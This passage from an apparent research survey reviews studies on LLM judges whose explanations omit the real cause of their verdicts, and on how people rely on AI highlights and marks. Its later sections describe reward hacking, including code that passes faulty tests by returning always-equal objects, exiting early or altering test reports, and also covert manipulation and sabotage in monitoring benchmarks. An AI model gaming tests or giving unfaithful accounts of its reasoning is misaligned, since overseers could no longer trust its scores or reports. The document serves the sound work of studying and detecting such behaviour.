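Removal and repair test the reasons a judge gives. To find a reason it leaves out, a tester has to change something that should be irrelevant and check whether the verdict and the explanation both change in response.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, did this with six language models as judges. They took 100 pairs of answers to factual questions from the ELI5 dataset and 100 pairs of stories from LitBench, a test of creative writing. Each judge chose the better text in each pair and gave a brief reason. The researchers added an invented label for each text below the pair, saying, for example, that the first was written in 2025 and the second in 1950. They then swapped the labels, changed nothing else, and asked again.

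These studies report how much more often a judge picked the first text when it had the favoured label. For example, in an earlier study, *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), GPT-4o picked the first ELI5 answer in 72% of pairs when it was labelled as from 2025 and in 42% when it was labelled as from 1950, a shift of 30 percentage points. This is a net figure, so if any verdicts moved the other way, more than 30 of the 100 pairs changed.

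The table shows some of the 2026 study's results for the date label.

| Judge | Texts | Shift towards the newer label (points) | Reasons that mention the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | ELI5 | 30 | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | ELI5 | 37 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | ELI5 | 37 | 46% |
| Qwen3 235B | ELI5 | 32 | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B | LitBench | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | LitBench | 29 | 5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | LitBench | 71 | 0% |

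Claude 3 Haiku's choice between two stories depended mostly on an invented date, but none of its reasons mentioned it. A developer reading those reasons would have found only comments about the writing. Qwen3's reasons on ELI5 mentioned the date more than half the time, yet its choices still shifted by 32 points, so mentioning the date didn't remove its influence. Qwen3's reasons were also an unreliable sign of that influence, because on stories they almost never mentioned the date even though the shift was nearly as large.

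Judges' reasons also mentioned labels that seemed to have little or no effect on their choices. When the labels gave the author's ethnicity, 46% of Qwen3's reasons on ELI5 mentioned it, but the model's choices shifted by only 3 points. For Gemma 3, 25% of reasons mentioned ethnicity, and its choices didn't shift at all. These are net figures, so opposite changes could have cancelled out. Still, whether a reason mentioned a label wasn't good evidence of whether the label had affected the choice.

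The date label has some relevance to a factual question. An explanation of genetics from 1950 is more likely to be out of date, and a judge that can't check the facts might reasonably take that into account. This weakens the charge of bias on ELI5, but not the charge of unfaithfulness, because a judge with a sensible reason for its preference could have stated it. The justification is much weaker for stories.

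The design probably made omissions more likely. The instructions asked for the verdict first and then a brief explanation, so the explanation couldn't have influenced the verdict. They also told judges to consider correctness and clarity, and a judge that took this literally would write about those qualities. Judges might mention the labels more often in a longer explanation written before the verdict.

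All six judges in the 2026 study date from 2024 and 2025, so these rates are poor estimates for the judges that developers use now. The earlier study included Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is somewhat newer than the 2026 study's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Its shifts for the date label were smaller, at 16 points on ELI5 and 4 on LitBench, but it shifted by 22 points towards stories labelled as human-written rather than machine-written. It never mentioned a label either. Improvement on one label therefore doesn't guarantee improvement on another, so developers would need to repeat the experiment on each new judge.

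### Locking the evidence before the score

If judges often choose first and explain afterwards, one remedy is to make them commit to their evidence before they choose. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated*, tested this with five small open models as judges, each with between seven and nine billion parameters. The judges compared summaries of the same document under five conditions:

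- **Blind:** the summaries had no labels.
- **Truth:** labels showed whether a language model or an older summarising program had written each summary.
- **Flip:** the two labels were the wrong way round.
- **Placebo:** the summaries had official-looking labels that carried no information.
- **Reveal-After:** the judge decided with the wrong labels, saw the correct ones, and decided again.

In most of the experiments, the same language model had paraphrased both summaries, so one of the "correct" labels had to be fictional. Two people checked 100 pairs and found no clear winner in 94 and 92 of them, respectively, so a strong preference that appeared only with the labels couldn't reflect the quality of the text.

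The researchers compared three sets of instructions. The simplest asked for a verdict and a short explanation. A structured version asked the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. The evidence lock, which they call Proof-Before-Preference, works in three steps:

1. The judge writes notes on each summary for the same four criteria and supports every note with a quotation or a reference to an exact passage. It may not give a score or a verdict yet.
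2. The notes become fixed. Using only the notes, the judge gives each summary a score from 0 to 5 on every criterion.
3. The scores are added up with equal weights to give the verdict, and the judge justifies it by referring to the notes.

The researchers also tried two attacks. One padded a summary with redundant text, and the other made its tone more confident without changing the facts. The table gives the range across the five judges.

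| Measure | Direct verdict | Structured criteria | Evidence lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties when there were no labels | 0% | 71–84% | 82–94% |
| Verdicts revised after the labels were corrected | 76–85% | 76–82% | 5–22% |
| Shift towards the padded summary (points) | 4–11 | 9–14 | 0–2 |
| Shift towards the confident summary (points) | 4–11 | 8–14 | 0–2 |
| Explanations that echoed the padding | 30–55% | 48–70% | 15–26% |

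Structured criteria without the lock did worst under both attacks. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that judges gave a confident tone too much credit under criteria such as fluency. Padding could work similarly, since a judge that must comment on completeness may mistake extra words for extra detail. The list of criteria seems to have given the judges more ways to justify a poor reason here, even though such a list makes an explanation look more rigorous.

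The lock's advantage is large, though ties account for some of it, because a judge that calls most pairs equal has few preferences to revise. Ties can't explain all of it. Judges with structured criteria also tied on most pairs when there were no labels, but with the "correct" labels they tied on only 8–22%, while locked judges still tied on 83–93%. A tie was usually the right answer because the pairs were nearly equal, so these results can't show whether a locked judge still recognises when one answer is better, which a reward model also has to do.

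The revision rates may partly reflect a general readiness to change an answer after being told of a mistake. When asked for a direct verdict without labels, Mistral and Zephyr split their choices almost evenly. With labels, both chose the same side in all 1,000 pairs, whether the labels were correct or swapped. The labels affected the judges' choices, but the verdicts didn't follow the labels' content. Yet the two judges revised 76% and 82% of their verdicts after being told the labels had been wrong.

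The lock also didn't remove the effect completely. With the wrong labels, Gemma judged 92% of pairs to be ties, but it changed 22% of its verdicts after the correction. Only 8% of its original verdicts were preferences, so in at least 14% of pairs it must have changed a tie to a preference after seeing new labels for the same texts.

Tapwal and colleagues also acknowledge that they studied only summaries, didn't report confidence intervals and didn't repeat the experiments with different random seeds. They describe stability under irrelevant labels as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable explanation. A judge could ignore every label and still give a false account of why it preferred one summary.

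The lock is also weaker than its name suggests, because under the published instructions the judge can see the summaries and their labels while it writes its notes. A judge that favours one author could quote the best passages from that author's summary and the worst from the other, then score the notes fairly. The scoring step also relies on the judge obeying the instruction to use only the notes. A stricter version would hide the labels from the start and have a separate model score the notes without ever seeing the summaries.

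### What an open scoring rule leaves hidden

Marks that determine the score by a fixed rule seem to avoid these problems, but the rule explains only how the marks produce the score, not why the judge placed them where it did.

Suppose a judge scores the Eiffel Tower answer with the translation formula, which deducts five points for a major error. It marks "1899" as a major error, so the score is −5. The developer corrects the date and runs the judge again. The judge now marks "330 metres" as a major error, although the height is right, and the score is still −5. When the developer removes the hedge, the judge marks nothing and the score is 0. Anyone could recompute all three scores from the marks, but only the edits show that the hedge caused the judge to mark errors.

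The tests in this section therefore still apply, but the tester has to watch the marks as well as the score. Deleting a mark from the list doesn't show whether it was faithful, because the score is calculated from the marks and will change either way. If the mark was faithful, repairing the marked passage and running the judge again should make that mark disappear and leave the others mostly where they were. Swapping the author labels should leave all the marks in place.

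Reward models with several named scores have the same limitation. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026) describes a reward model that rates an answer on five qualities and takes the plain average, so a rating of 2 adds exactly 0.4 to the overall score. But if the rating should have been 4, the average doesn't show what in the answer misled the model. Jiang and colleagues also criticize dividing a reward into qualities because it doesn't explain why the model gave each quality its rating.

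ArmoRM is less open because its rule for combining scores changes from prompt to prompt. It produces 19 named scores, and a small learned component sets their weights based on the prompt. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) explains that the named scores come from a simple linear regression on the features of an existing reward model. The regression finds the combination of features that best predicts human ratings. If people tended to rate longer answers as more helpful, a score named "helpfulness" could partly measure length, and readers couldn't tell this from the name.

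In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) warns about exact breakdowns of a score. He divides a reward into contributions from the model's internal components, such as its attention layers, and these contributions add up exactly to the reward. To test what each component did, he then took about 695 pairs of answers, replaced the component's activity on one answer with its activity on the other, and measured how far the reward moved.

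The rank correlation between the components' contributions and their effects averaged −0.027 for ArmoRM and −0.256 for Skywork, another widely used reward model. If the contributions reflected causes, the components with the largest contributions would also have had the largest effects, and the correlation would have been close to 1. One likely reason it wasn't is that other parts of the network can compensate when a component changes, which the sum doesn't capture.

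The experiment faces an objection similar to the one about cut-up text, because swapping activity can put a network into a state that no real answer would produce. Nadaf's software includes a check that flags such cases. The experiment also tested internal components, not words or named qualities, and for ArmoRM it used the average of the 19 scores. Testing whether each of those scores measures what its name suggests would require editing one quality of an answer at a time and seeing which scores change.

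## How people use marks and explanations when they check AI output

Changing an output and scoring it again can show whether a mark is faithful, but not whether the mark helps people make better decisions. To test that, researchers compare people's accuracy on the same outputs with and without help. They also need to separate the cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong, because an average can hide over-reliance. If help raises accuracy by 10 percentage points on the 90% of answers the AI got right and lowers it by 40 points on the 10% it got wrong, average accuracy still rises by 5 points.

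In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 crowdworkers judged claims that other people had written to fool fact-checkers. Some saw only the claim, some also saw ten passages from Wikipedia, and some saw ChatGPT's verdict with a short explanation based on those passages.

| What people saw | Accuracy overall | When ChatGPT was right | When ChatGPT was wrong | Minutes per claim |
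|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% | – |
| Claim and passages | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| Claim and explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |

When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who saw only the claim. Common reasons the first group gave were that the explanation looked convincing, or that they trusted it because they knew nothing about the topic. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy and time would miss this problem and choose the explanations.

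### Evidence, reasoning and verdicts

An explanation like ChatGPT's combines evidence, an argument and a verdict. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested which of these help and which mislead. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini had given to real users, and trained fact-checkers established whether each sentence was accurate.

The researchers then trained a fact-checking model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, picks out relevant quotations, explains what they imply for each claim and gives a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the most common verdict. They took the share of usable runs that agreed with this verdict as the model's confidence.

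The model was right about 87.7% of the sentences. Individual raters recruited online were right 75.1% of the time, and their majority vote was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 62% or lower, the model was right 60.5% of the time and the raters' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Using the raters' majority vote on those sentences and the model's answers on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

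Jain and colleagues next asked whether raters would do better on the 280 hard sentences if they could see the model's work. This isn't obvious, since the model did worse than the raters there. Ten groups, with 72 people each on average, worked under different conditions:

- One group worked without help.
- One saw the model's search queries and results.
- One saw the search results and the quotations that the model had selected, copied word for word from the websites.
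- Six saw different combinations of the model's evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence.
- One saw a debate, made up of two full outputs that argued for opposite verdicts.

The table shows how often individual raters were right under five of these conditions. Jain and colleagues don't state the 45% in their text, but it follows from the other figures.

| What raters saw | Overall | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
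|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Debate | 64.9% | No significant change | No significant change |

Search results with quotations were the only display that significantly raised overall accuracy. They improved accuracy when the model was right and did not reduce it when the model was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdicts helped even more when the model was right, but it lowered accuracy when the model was wrong, which cancelled most of that gain.

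Verdicts seem to mislead raters most when something else makes them look credible. Raters over-relied on verdicts shown with evidence and reasoning, and on verdicts shown with only a confidence figure. When raters saw a verdict alone, or reasoning without a verdict, their accuracy on the model's mistakes fell by less, and that drop could have been due to chance.

A typical localized judgment includes both a verdict (the score) and supporting detail (a highlighted passage and often a comment). These results suggest showing reviewers the passage first and the score only after they have formed their own view. But a highlight only draws attention to text the reviewer already has, while a quotation from a website adds new information, so highlights without a score might help less than the quotations did.

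Jain and colleagues divided the sentences by whether the model's final verdict was right, but they acknowledge that the evidence could have been sound even when the verdict was wrong. That may also explain why the quotations were harmless, and it wouldn't apply to marks. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people can resist bad evidence.

Raters over-relied on the model's output even though the interface warned them in several places that it could mislead them. In a separate test, offering to double raters' hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their answers right didn't reduce over-reliance. Every display also made raters slower than those working without help, so they weren't simply saving time.

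The researchers then collected more ratings from people who saw the search results and quotations. These raters' majority vote was right on 84.5% of the hard sentences. Combining their votes on those sentences with the model's verdicts on the easier ones gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, which is 3.6 percentage points higher than the model alone and 2 points higher than the combination with unaided raters. However, people from the earlier rounds could take part again, so practice may explain some of the 2-point gain.

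### When raters gain experience

A later round supports that suspicion. The pool of raters had more practice by then, and without help they were right on 74.1% of the hard sentences, up from 67.3%. The quotations no longer made a significant difference, and seeing the model's full output, including its reasoning, verdicts and confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0%.

The effect on the combined system was smaller. Overall accuracy was 90.3% with unaided raters, 90.5% with raters who saw the quotations and 88.9% with raters who saw the full output, so even with the harmful display the combination was slightly more accurate than the model alone. But the full output is also the display most like a detailed written judgment. A developer who tested such a display on new raters would need to test it again once those raters had experience, because a display that helps beginners make better decisions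 can worsen those of experienced reviewers.

### Highlights on supporting facts

None of the DeepMind displays highlighted parts of the sentence itself. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) studied highlights. They instructed a language model to repeat the question with tags around the key facts, then tag the parts of its answer that rely on those facts. The interface shows matching tags in the same colour, so a reader can see which part of the question supports which part of the answer.

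The researchers collected 120 of these answers to arithmetic and reading questions, half of them wrong. They asked 63 students to judge ten answers each, with at most two minutes per answer. Some students saw the highlights, and the others saw the same answers without them.

| Measure | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47.3 seconds | 62.4 seconds |
| Accuracy on correct answers | 84.5% | 78.8% |
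| Accuracy on incorrect answers | 54.8% | 72.2% |

Students with highlights decided about a quarter faster, but they accepted 45% of the wrong answers, compared with 28% for students without highlights. Individual students varied a lot and each group had about 30 people, so the 6-point gain in accuracy on correct answers could easily be due to chance, but the 17-point loss on wrong answers probably isn't.

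The way timeouts were scored may exaggerate both differences. When students ran out of time, Nguyen and colleagues recorded their judgment of the answer as "incorrect", which counted as a success if the answer was wrong and a failure if it was right. Students without highlights were slower and so probably ran out of time more often, which would have raised their measured accuracy on wrong answers and lowered it on correct ones.

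Nguyen and colleagues estimate that highlights would still raise people's overall accuracy by about 3 points on the datasets they used, because the models answer most of those questions correctly. Their arithmetic is right, but overall accuracy is a poor measure for someone whose job is to catch failures. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 900 of them correct, and people judge them as the students did.

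| Outcome | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 100 | 45 | 28 |
| Correct answers rejected, out of 900 | 140 | 191 |
| Overall accuracy | 81.5% | 78.2% |

The highlights improve overall accuracy, but people accept 17 more wrong answers when they use them. Someone who accepted every answer without reading it would be even more accurate, at 90%, without catching any of the wrong answers.

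### Marks on suspected errors

Marks can also point to errors in an output. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) tested this with Error Span Annotation, in which evaluators mark the errors in a translation and then rate it. A tool based on GPT-4 marked errors first, and professional translators could delete, change or add marks before giving their own rating.

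When a tool suggested error marks to people evaluating translations, the time they spent per marked error fell from 71 to 31 seconds, mostly because there were far more marks. Without the tool, evaluators marked an average of 0.45 errors per segment, which is usually about a sentence. With it, they started from an average of 1.51 suggested marks and had 1.63 after editing. The time per segment fell only from 58 to 52 seconds, so a company that pays translators to evaluate a fixed set of texts would save about 10% of their time.

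Zouhar and colleagues found little automation bias, their term for accepting a machine's suggestions without checking. The translators edited as many marks at the end of the task as at the beginning, so they didn't become careless. They also kept fewer of the tool's marks once it had missed a planted error, going from 84% in the documents just before the miss to 73% in those just after. Their ratings were closer to an independent expert evaluation than those of people who had worked without the tool.

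The marks still influenced translators' ratings, which averaged 76.7 out of 100 with AI marks and 81.8 without. The lower ratings may have been right if the tool pointed out errors that other evaluators had overlooked, but translators may also have lowered their ratings because the tool marked text that was fine.

The correlation between two translators' ratings of the same text also rose, from 0.376 to 0.533. This is weak evidence that the ratings improved, because people who see the same marks tend to agree even when the marks are wrong.

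A more serious concern is that the translators may have absorbed the tool's preferences. They rated a translation system based on GPT-4 highest, and so did the tool, which was also based on GPT-4. Zouhar and colleagues treat this as a sign of bias and suggest using different models for translating and marking. The same could happen when a policy and its reward model share a base model. Reviewers who follow the reward model's marks could become lenient towards the faults it fails to mark.

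### Why the two kinds of mark had different effects

The students became worse at spotting wrong answers, while the translators' judgments seem to have improved slightly. One plausible reason is that people respond differently to the two kinds of mark. Readers can dispute a mark on a suspected error, so they naturally look at the passage and decide whether it is wrong. A highlight on a supporting fact shows that the answer has some basis in the question. Readers who see matching colours may feel that somebody has already checked the answer, even if the reasoning between the facts is faulty.

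One of the answers that students wrongly accepted fits this explanation. A festival costs 420, a club will pay a fifth of it, and the organiser has 90. The model highlighted the right facts and correctly worked out that the club would pay 84. It then subtracted only the organiser's 90 from the cost and answered that 330 was still needed, instead of 246. The highlights were accurate, but none of them marked the mistake, which was leaving out the step of subtracting the club's 84.

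Other differences between the two studies could also explain the results. The translators were professionals who could edit every mark and rated a text on a scale, while the students had two minutes to give a yes-or-no judgment. The students' highlights came from the same model that had written the answer, whereas the translators' marks came from a separate tool. A fair comparison would give the same people the same outputs and change only the kind of mark.

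If the explanation is right, the marks most judges make should prompt reviewers to check the output, because they point out flaws, though they may also make reviewers too harsh. But to reveal a habit like the goblins in OpenAI's models, a reward model would also have to mark the passages that raised the score. Reviewers could easily read such a mark as a sign that the passage is good, much as the students read the highlights. The display would have to make clear that the mark shows only the reward model's preference.

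### Telling people what to check

A judge could also list questions for reviewers to ask. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 two-choice questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. For each one, participants saw an answer with reasons from a 2023 version of GPT-4, knowing that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online.

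Half of the participants also received a list of points to check, which the same model had written and ranked by priority. In one example, the model had to choose between two Lojban translations of a sentence about crying at a funeral. Its list included looking up the exact meanings of the two verbs that distinguished the translations. Experts confirmed that whenever the model's answer was wrong, at least one point on its list was likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

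The list didn't help. Participants who had it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups would have done slightly better by accepting every answer, since the model was right 75% of the time. Doing research made both groups more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what people already believe.

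This is discouraging for marks, because the lists pointed to something worth checking, as a good mark should. But often fewer than half of the points on a list were useful, so participants may have spent their 20 minutes on the rest. They were also working in fields they didn't know, whereas a programmer has a much better chance of seeing what is wrong with a marked line of code.

Showing people arguments for both sides has done more to help them resist wrong answers. In an earlier experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people discussed similar questions with a chatbot, and half of them first read its arguments for each of the two possible answers. That half was right more often than the others when the chatbot's own answer was wrong, but its overall accuracy wasn't significantly better. Si and colleagues found that explanations for and against a claim reduced over-reliance but didn't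 beat the Wikipedia passages. The DeepMind debate caused no over-reliance, but it didn't help when the model was right. It contained twice as much text as the next longest display, and raters may have ignored it.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, used questions on science, facts, long documents and deception. On 122 questions where GPT-5 mini was unsure, they showed participants the model's two most likely answers with a brief explanation of each, but without a debate between the two.

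| Questions | Without suggestions | With two suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Model right (46) | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| Model wrong (76) | 19.3% | 24.6% |
| All | 28.4% | 38.3% |

The suggestions helped mainly when the model was right, since the gain on questions it got wrong could be due to chance. The results show only that the suggestions did little to help people correct the model's mistakes. Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, but that term means doing worse than without help, and participants didn't do worse when the model was wrong. They tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right. Everyone was also allowed to use other AI tools as long as they didn't rely on them exclusively, so the study doesn't compare people with AI to people without it.

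### Text without marks

When a judge marks some passages, reviewers may assume that it has checked the rest and found nothing wrong. One of Nguyen and colleagues' examples shows how this could happen. A passage about an American football game mentioned three field goals by a kicker in the fourth quarter. The model highlighted only the first two and answered "two". Students accepted the answer, although the passage in front of them also mentioned the third.

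Trusting unmarked text can be reasonable. Suppose 100 of 1,000 passages contain a fault, and a judge marks 80 of these along with 180 sound passages. Of the 740 unmarked passages, 20 are faulty. That is 2.7%, compared with 10% of all passages, so a reviewer with little time should read the marked ones first.

The judge's misses become a problem if they have something in common. If all 20 are special cases written to pass a test, a reviewer who reads only marked passages will never see that kind of fault, however many outputs they check. Reward hacking is likely to produce this pattern, because a policy gains reward from faults that the reward model doesn't penalise.

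The best evidence on whether people neglect unmarked text comes from the planted errors in the translation study. Zouhar and colleagues put random words in some translations, the same attention check that Kocmi and colleagues used, and made sure the tool didn't mark them. The table compares how people with and without AI marks handled these passages.

| Measure | Without AI marks | With AI marks |
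|---|---|---|
| Gave the damaged version a lower rating | 86% | 76% |
| Marked the nonsense | 56% | 71% |

Translators with AI marks were more likely to mark the nonsense themselves, so they hadn't stopped reading the unmarked text. But they were less likely to rate the damaged version lower than the intact one, perhaps because the tool's other marks had already lowered their rating of the intact version. Random words are also easy to notice. A fluent sentence with the wrong meaning would be a harder test, and more like the faults that a trained policy produces.

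In the same study, translators added no marks to 88% of the segments that the tool left unmarked. Zouhar and colleagues take this as a sign that the tool misses little. It could also mean that translators read those segments less carefully. People without AI help left most segments unmarked too, so the figure alone isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

The researchers also showed that skipping these segments entirely would save almost a quarter of the cost and change the order of only one pair of translation systems. That makes skipping them worthwhile for ranking systems by average quality. But evaluators would be certain to miss a rare fault that the tool can't detect whenever it was the only fault in a segment, because nobody would read that segment.

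An AI can also leave out the question that matters. In another of Xu and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5 mini split each task into smaller questions, answered them and passed the ones it was unsure about to people. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long documents, but made no difference on tasks where people had to decide whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. The model's questions were about the subject of the conversation. For a chat about gardening, they covered the gardening advice but not whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. People therefore spent their effort on parts of the task that didn't include the suspicious behaviour.

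One remedy is to have reviewers read a random sample of unmarked text as carefully as the marked text. This would show how often the judge misses faults that people can recognise, and what kinds it misses. A display could also distinguish text that the judge found sound from text that it didn't assess, though reviewers would need some reason to believe the label.

### What these experiments leave out

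None of these studies had people audit a reward model or look for reward hacking. The closest is Xu and colleagues' work on deception, in which participants read transcripts from three collections and judged whether the AI's behaviour was suspicious. In one collection, an assistant secretly tries to get a user to click a link, run code or hand over an email address. In another, SHADE-Arena, an agent may be sabotaging its task.

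On the hidden-aim transcripts, people's majority vote was right 83.3% of the time and GPT-5 mini was right 81.7% of the time, but they made different mistakes. People noticed social manipulation, such as steering a researcher towards giving an email address, while the model noticed technical threats, such as disguised links. On SHADE-Arena, people were right 42.2% of the time and the model 57.8%.

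Across the three collections, the model's confidence gave almost no information about whether it was right. DeepMind's method of sending uncertain cases to people would therefore have been little better than choosing cases at random. If the same holds for reward hacking, reviewers couldn't use a judge's confidence to choose which outputs to examine.

Even these participants were judging an AI's behaviour, whereas someone auditing a reward model has to work out what the model rewards, often from many outputs. In all of these experiments, researchers could grade people's decisions without knowing how the AI made its own. The experiments therefore provide no evidence on whether faithful marks help people more than merely plausible ones.

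An experiment could test this with a reward model that has a known flaw, such as a penalty for hedging. One group of reviewers would see its scores alone, another would also see marks on the hedges, and a third would instead see marks on factual errors that had little effect on the score. Each group would predict how particular edits would change the score. The experimenters would then make the edits, rescore the outputs and compare the new scores with each group's predictions.

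## Detecting reward hacking from localized judgments

Even a careful reviewer can find a reward hack only if a mark can point to it. A mark can point to a fabricated citation or a faked test result, but a flattering tone runs through a whole answer, and an omission leaves nothing to highlight. Mentions of goblins in the outputs of OpenAI's models were a problem only because there were so many of them, so marking a single mention would not have revealed the problem.

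### Hacks with and without a place

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduces RewardHackBench, a test made of 1,203 answer pairs, each with a sound answer and a hacked one containing a deliberate fault. For 784 pairs on law, policy and compliance, two New York attorneys drafted or revised the questions and sound answers. GPT-5 mini then rewrote each sound answer to add the fault while keeping the length and structure. The other 419 pairs came from an existing test of general requests.

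The faults follow 13 patterns in five families. The table gives the share of pairs in which a model scored the sound answer higher, as a range from the worst to the best of eight open reward models. Guessing would give 50%. These reward models don't produce marks, so the last column is inferred from the kind of fault.

| Family | What the hacked answer does | Sound answer scored higher | Is there a place to mark? |
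|---|---|---|---|
| Surface mimicry | Relies on fake or unsupported authority | 55–90% | Yes, the false authority |
| Broken reasoning | Omits a required step or reverses a key burden, such as who must prove a claim | 66–89% | For a reversal, but not for an omission |
| Sycophancy | Agrees too much with the user or drops caveats | 63–86% | Sometimes, if one sentence is clearly too strong |
| Off-topic | Answers a related but different question | 47–92% | Only the whole answer |
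| Style over substance | Hides a flaw behind polished writing | 72–88% | For the flaw, but not for the polish |

A reward model can favor a flawed answer even when the flaw is easy to mark. On one surface pattern, the smallest model scored the sound answer higher in only 34% of pairs, while the largest did so in 98%.

Hedge stripping, which removes caveats, is harder to mark. One reward model preferred the careful answer in only 21% of these pairs. A judge that sees only the overconfident answer has no caveat to highlight. It could mark a sentence as too certain, but only if it knows enough law to see that a caveat belongs there. A judge that sees both answers could find the difference without that knowledge.

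Fein and colleagues found biases in reward models that are even harder to locate. They gave five reward models pairs of answers to school mathematics questions, one wrong and one right, of similar length and averaging under 200 words. They then replaced the right answers with padded but still correct versions averaging 477 words. An older reward model picked the right answer more often when it was padded. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, picked it less often when it was padded. Those models can score a short wrong answer above a long right one, and the short answer's brevity can't be traced to any one passage.

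The same five models also responded to how closely an answer resembled the writing of particular language models, and to the order of the answers. Both biases are hard to expose by marking part of an answer, because a language model's style runs through every sentence and the order isn't in the text. The penalty for hedging is the easiest bias in this study to expose this way, because a phrase like "I'm not entirely sure" has a clear beginning and end.

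### When hacking began

Some hacks have a place in every output but don't look like hacks in any of them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, created such hacks on purpose. In rubric-based training, a judge model scores answers against a written list of criteria. The researchers paired an ordinary judge with a second one that looked only for a chosen feature, and trained a small policy on the sum:

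$$\text{reward} = \text{clean score} + 0.5\,b$$

Here $b$ is 1 if the answer contains the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The feature was a set of favoured words, a warm closing phrase, self-praise or a fixed format. The clean score comes from an ordinary judge model, which has its own biases, so it is only a reference for quality.

The reward gap is the average difference between the reward and the clean score. A gap of 0.10 means that 20% of answers earned the bonus. In ordinary training, developers can't calculate this gap because they have only one score, which already includes the judge's biases.

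The researchers tested each feature on instruction-following tasks and on medical questions, for a total of eight runs. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of them. They dated the start of hacking to the first training step at which both the reward gap and the share of top-scoring answers with the feature had passed their thresholds. They repeated this with 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most common result.

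They then tested whether several detectors could find that step without access to the clean score or the bonus. Their detection agent could read answers, total scores and criteria from any step and run its own code. It compared early and late answers, identified a possible shortcut, counted how often it appeared, and narrowed down when it spread. A simpler monitor examined three answers from each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judged each step separately.

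| Run | Start of hacking (step) | Agent's estimate | Fixed monitor's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 | 482 | 332 |
| Instructions, favoured words | 116 | 132 | 169 |
| Instructions, fixed format | 301 | 383 | 283 |
| Medical, favoured words | 91 | 86 | No alarm |
| Medical, warm closing | 68 | 75 | No alarm |
| Medical, self-praise | 460 | 454 | No alarm |

The agent's 82-step error on the format run is less serious than it looks because hacking spread slowly there, and its start ranges from step 301 to step 443 depending on the threshold. Giving the fixed monitor the scores as well didn't help, and it still missed three runs.

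One of the medical runs shows why comparing training steps works. The policy learned to end its answers with an invitation that included the words "feel free". A doctor might well write that, so a judge reading one answer has no reason to mark it as a flaw. The agent found that the phrase was rare or absent in early answers but kept appearing in later ones.

Shortcuts can also be hard to detect when they appear in good answers. In the three runs where hacking began before step 120, early answers with the feature were about as likely to be good as answers without it. In the two self-praise runs, where the feature was more typical of poor answers, hacking began after more than 450 steps. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but a judge that looks for flaws would probably have the most trouble detecting the shortcuts that spread earliest.

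People need to compare answers across training steps mainly to discover which feature matters. Once they know, they can find it in single answers. Five of the paper's authors labelled 120 answers from four runs for the target feature without knowing the training step, and any two of them agreed 85% of the time on average.

The experiment doesn't prove that the agent did better because it made comparisons. In the four runs where the researchers counted tokens, the agent used about 17 times as many as the fixed monitor, so it may have done better partly by reading more. General-purpose coding agents also found hacking in all six runs, though they dated it less accurately. A development run gives more direct evidence about the role of comparison. An agent based on another model, which mostly compared the first and last steps, recognised the hack but put its start at step 631 instead of 116.

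All six runs contained hacking, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise false alarms in ordinary training. A detector that always raised an alarm would have caught all six. The agent could also identify roughly when the hacking occurred but name the wrong cause. In the run with warm closings, it was only seven steps off, but it described the problem as padding with commentary. A developer who acted on that description might have penalised long answers and left the real bias in place.

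### Marks from the policy's internal states

All the detectors so far use the text the policy wrote. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, instead scored each token from the policy's internal activity while it wrote. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, before and after training on programming problems with faulty tests. A program could pass without solving the problem by returning an object that counts as equal to everything, ending the process before the tests finished, or altering the test report. The instructions described these exploits and told the model not to use them. The model used an exploit in 5 of 1,995 responses before the training and in about half afterwards.

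To build the detector, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 write examples of hacking and honest work. They ran these examples through the original model, from before the hacking began, and trained a small network on the model's internal states to tell the two apart. They then applied the network, unchanged, to responses from the trained model.

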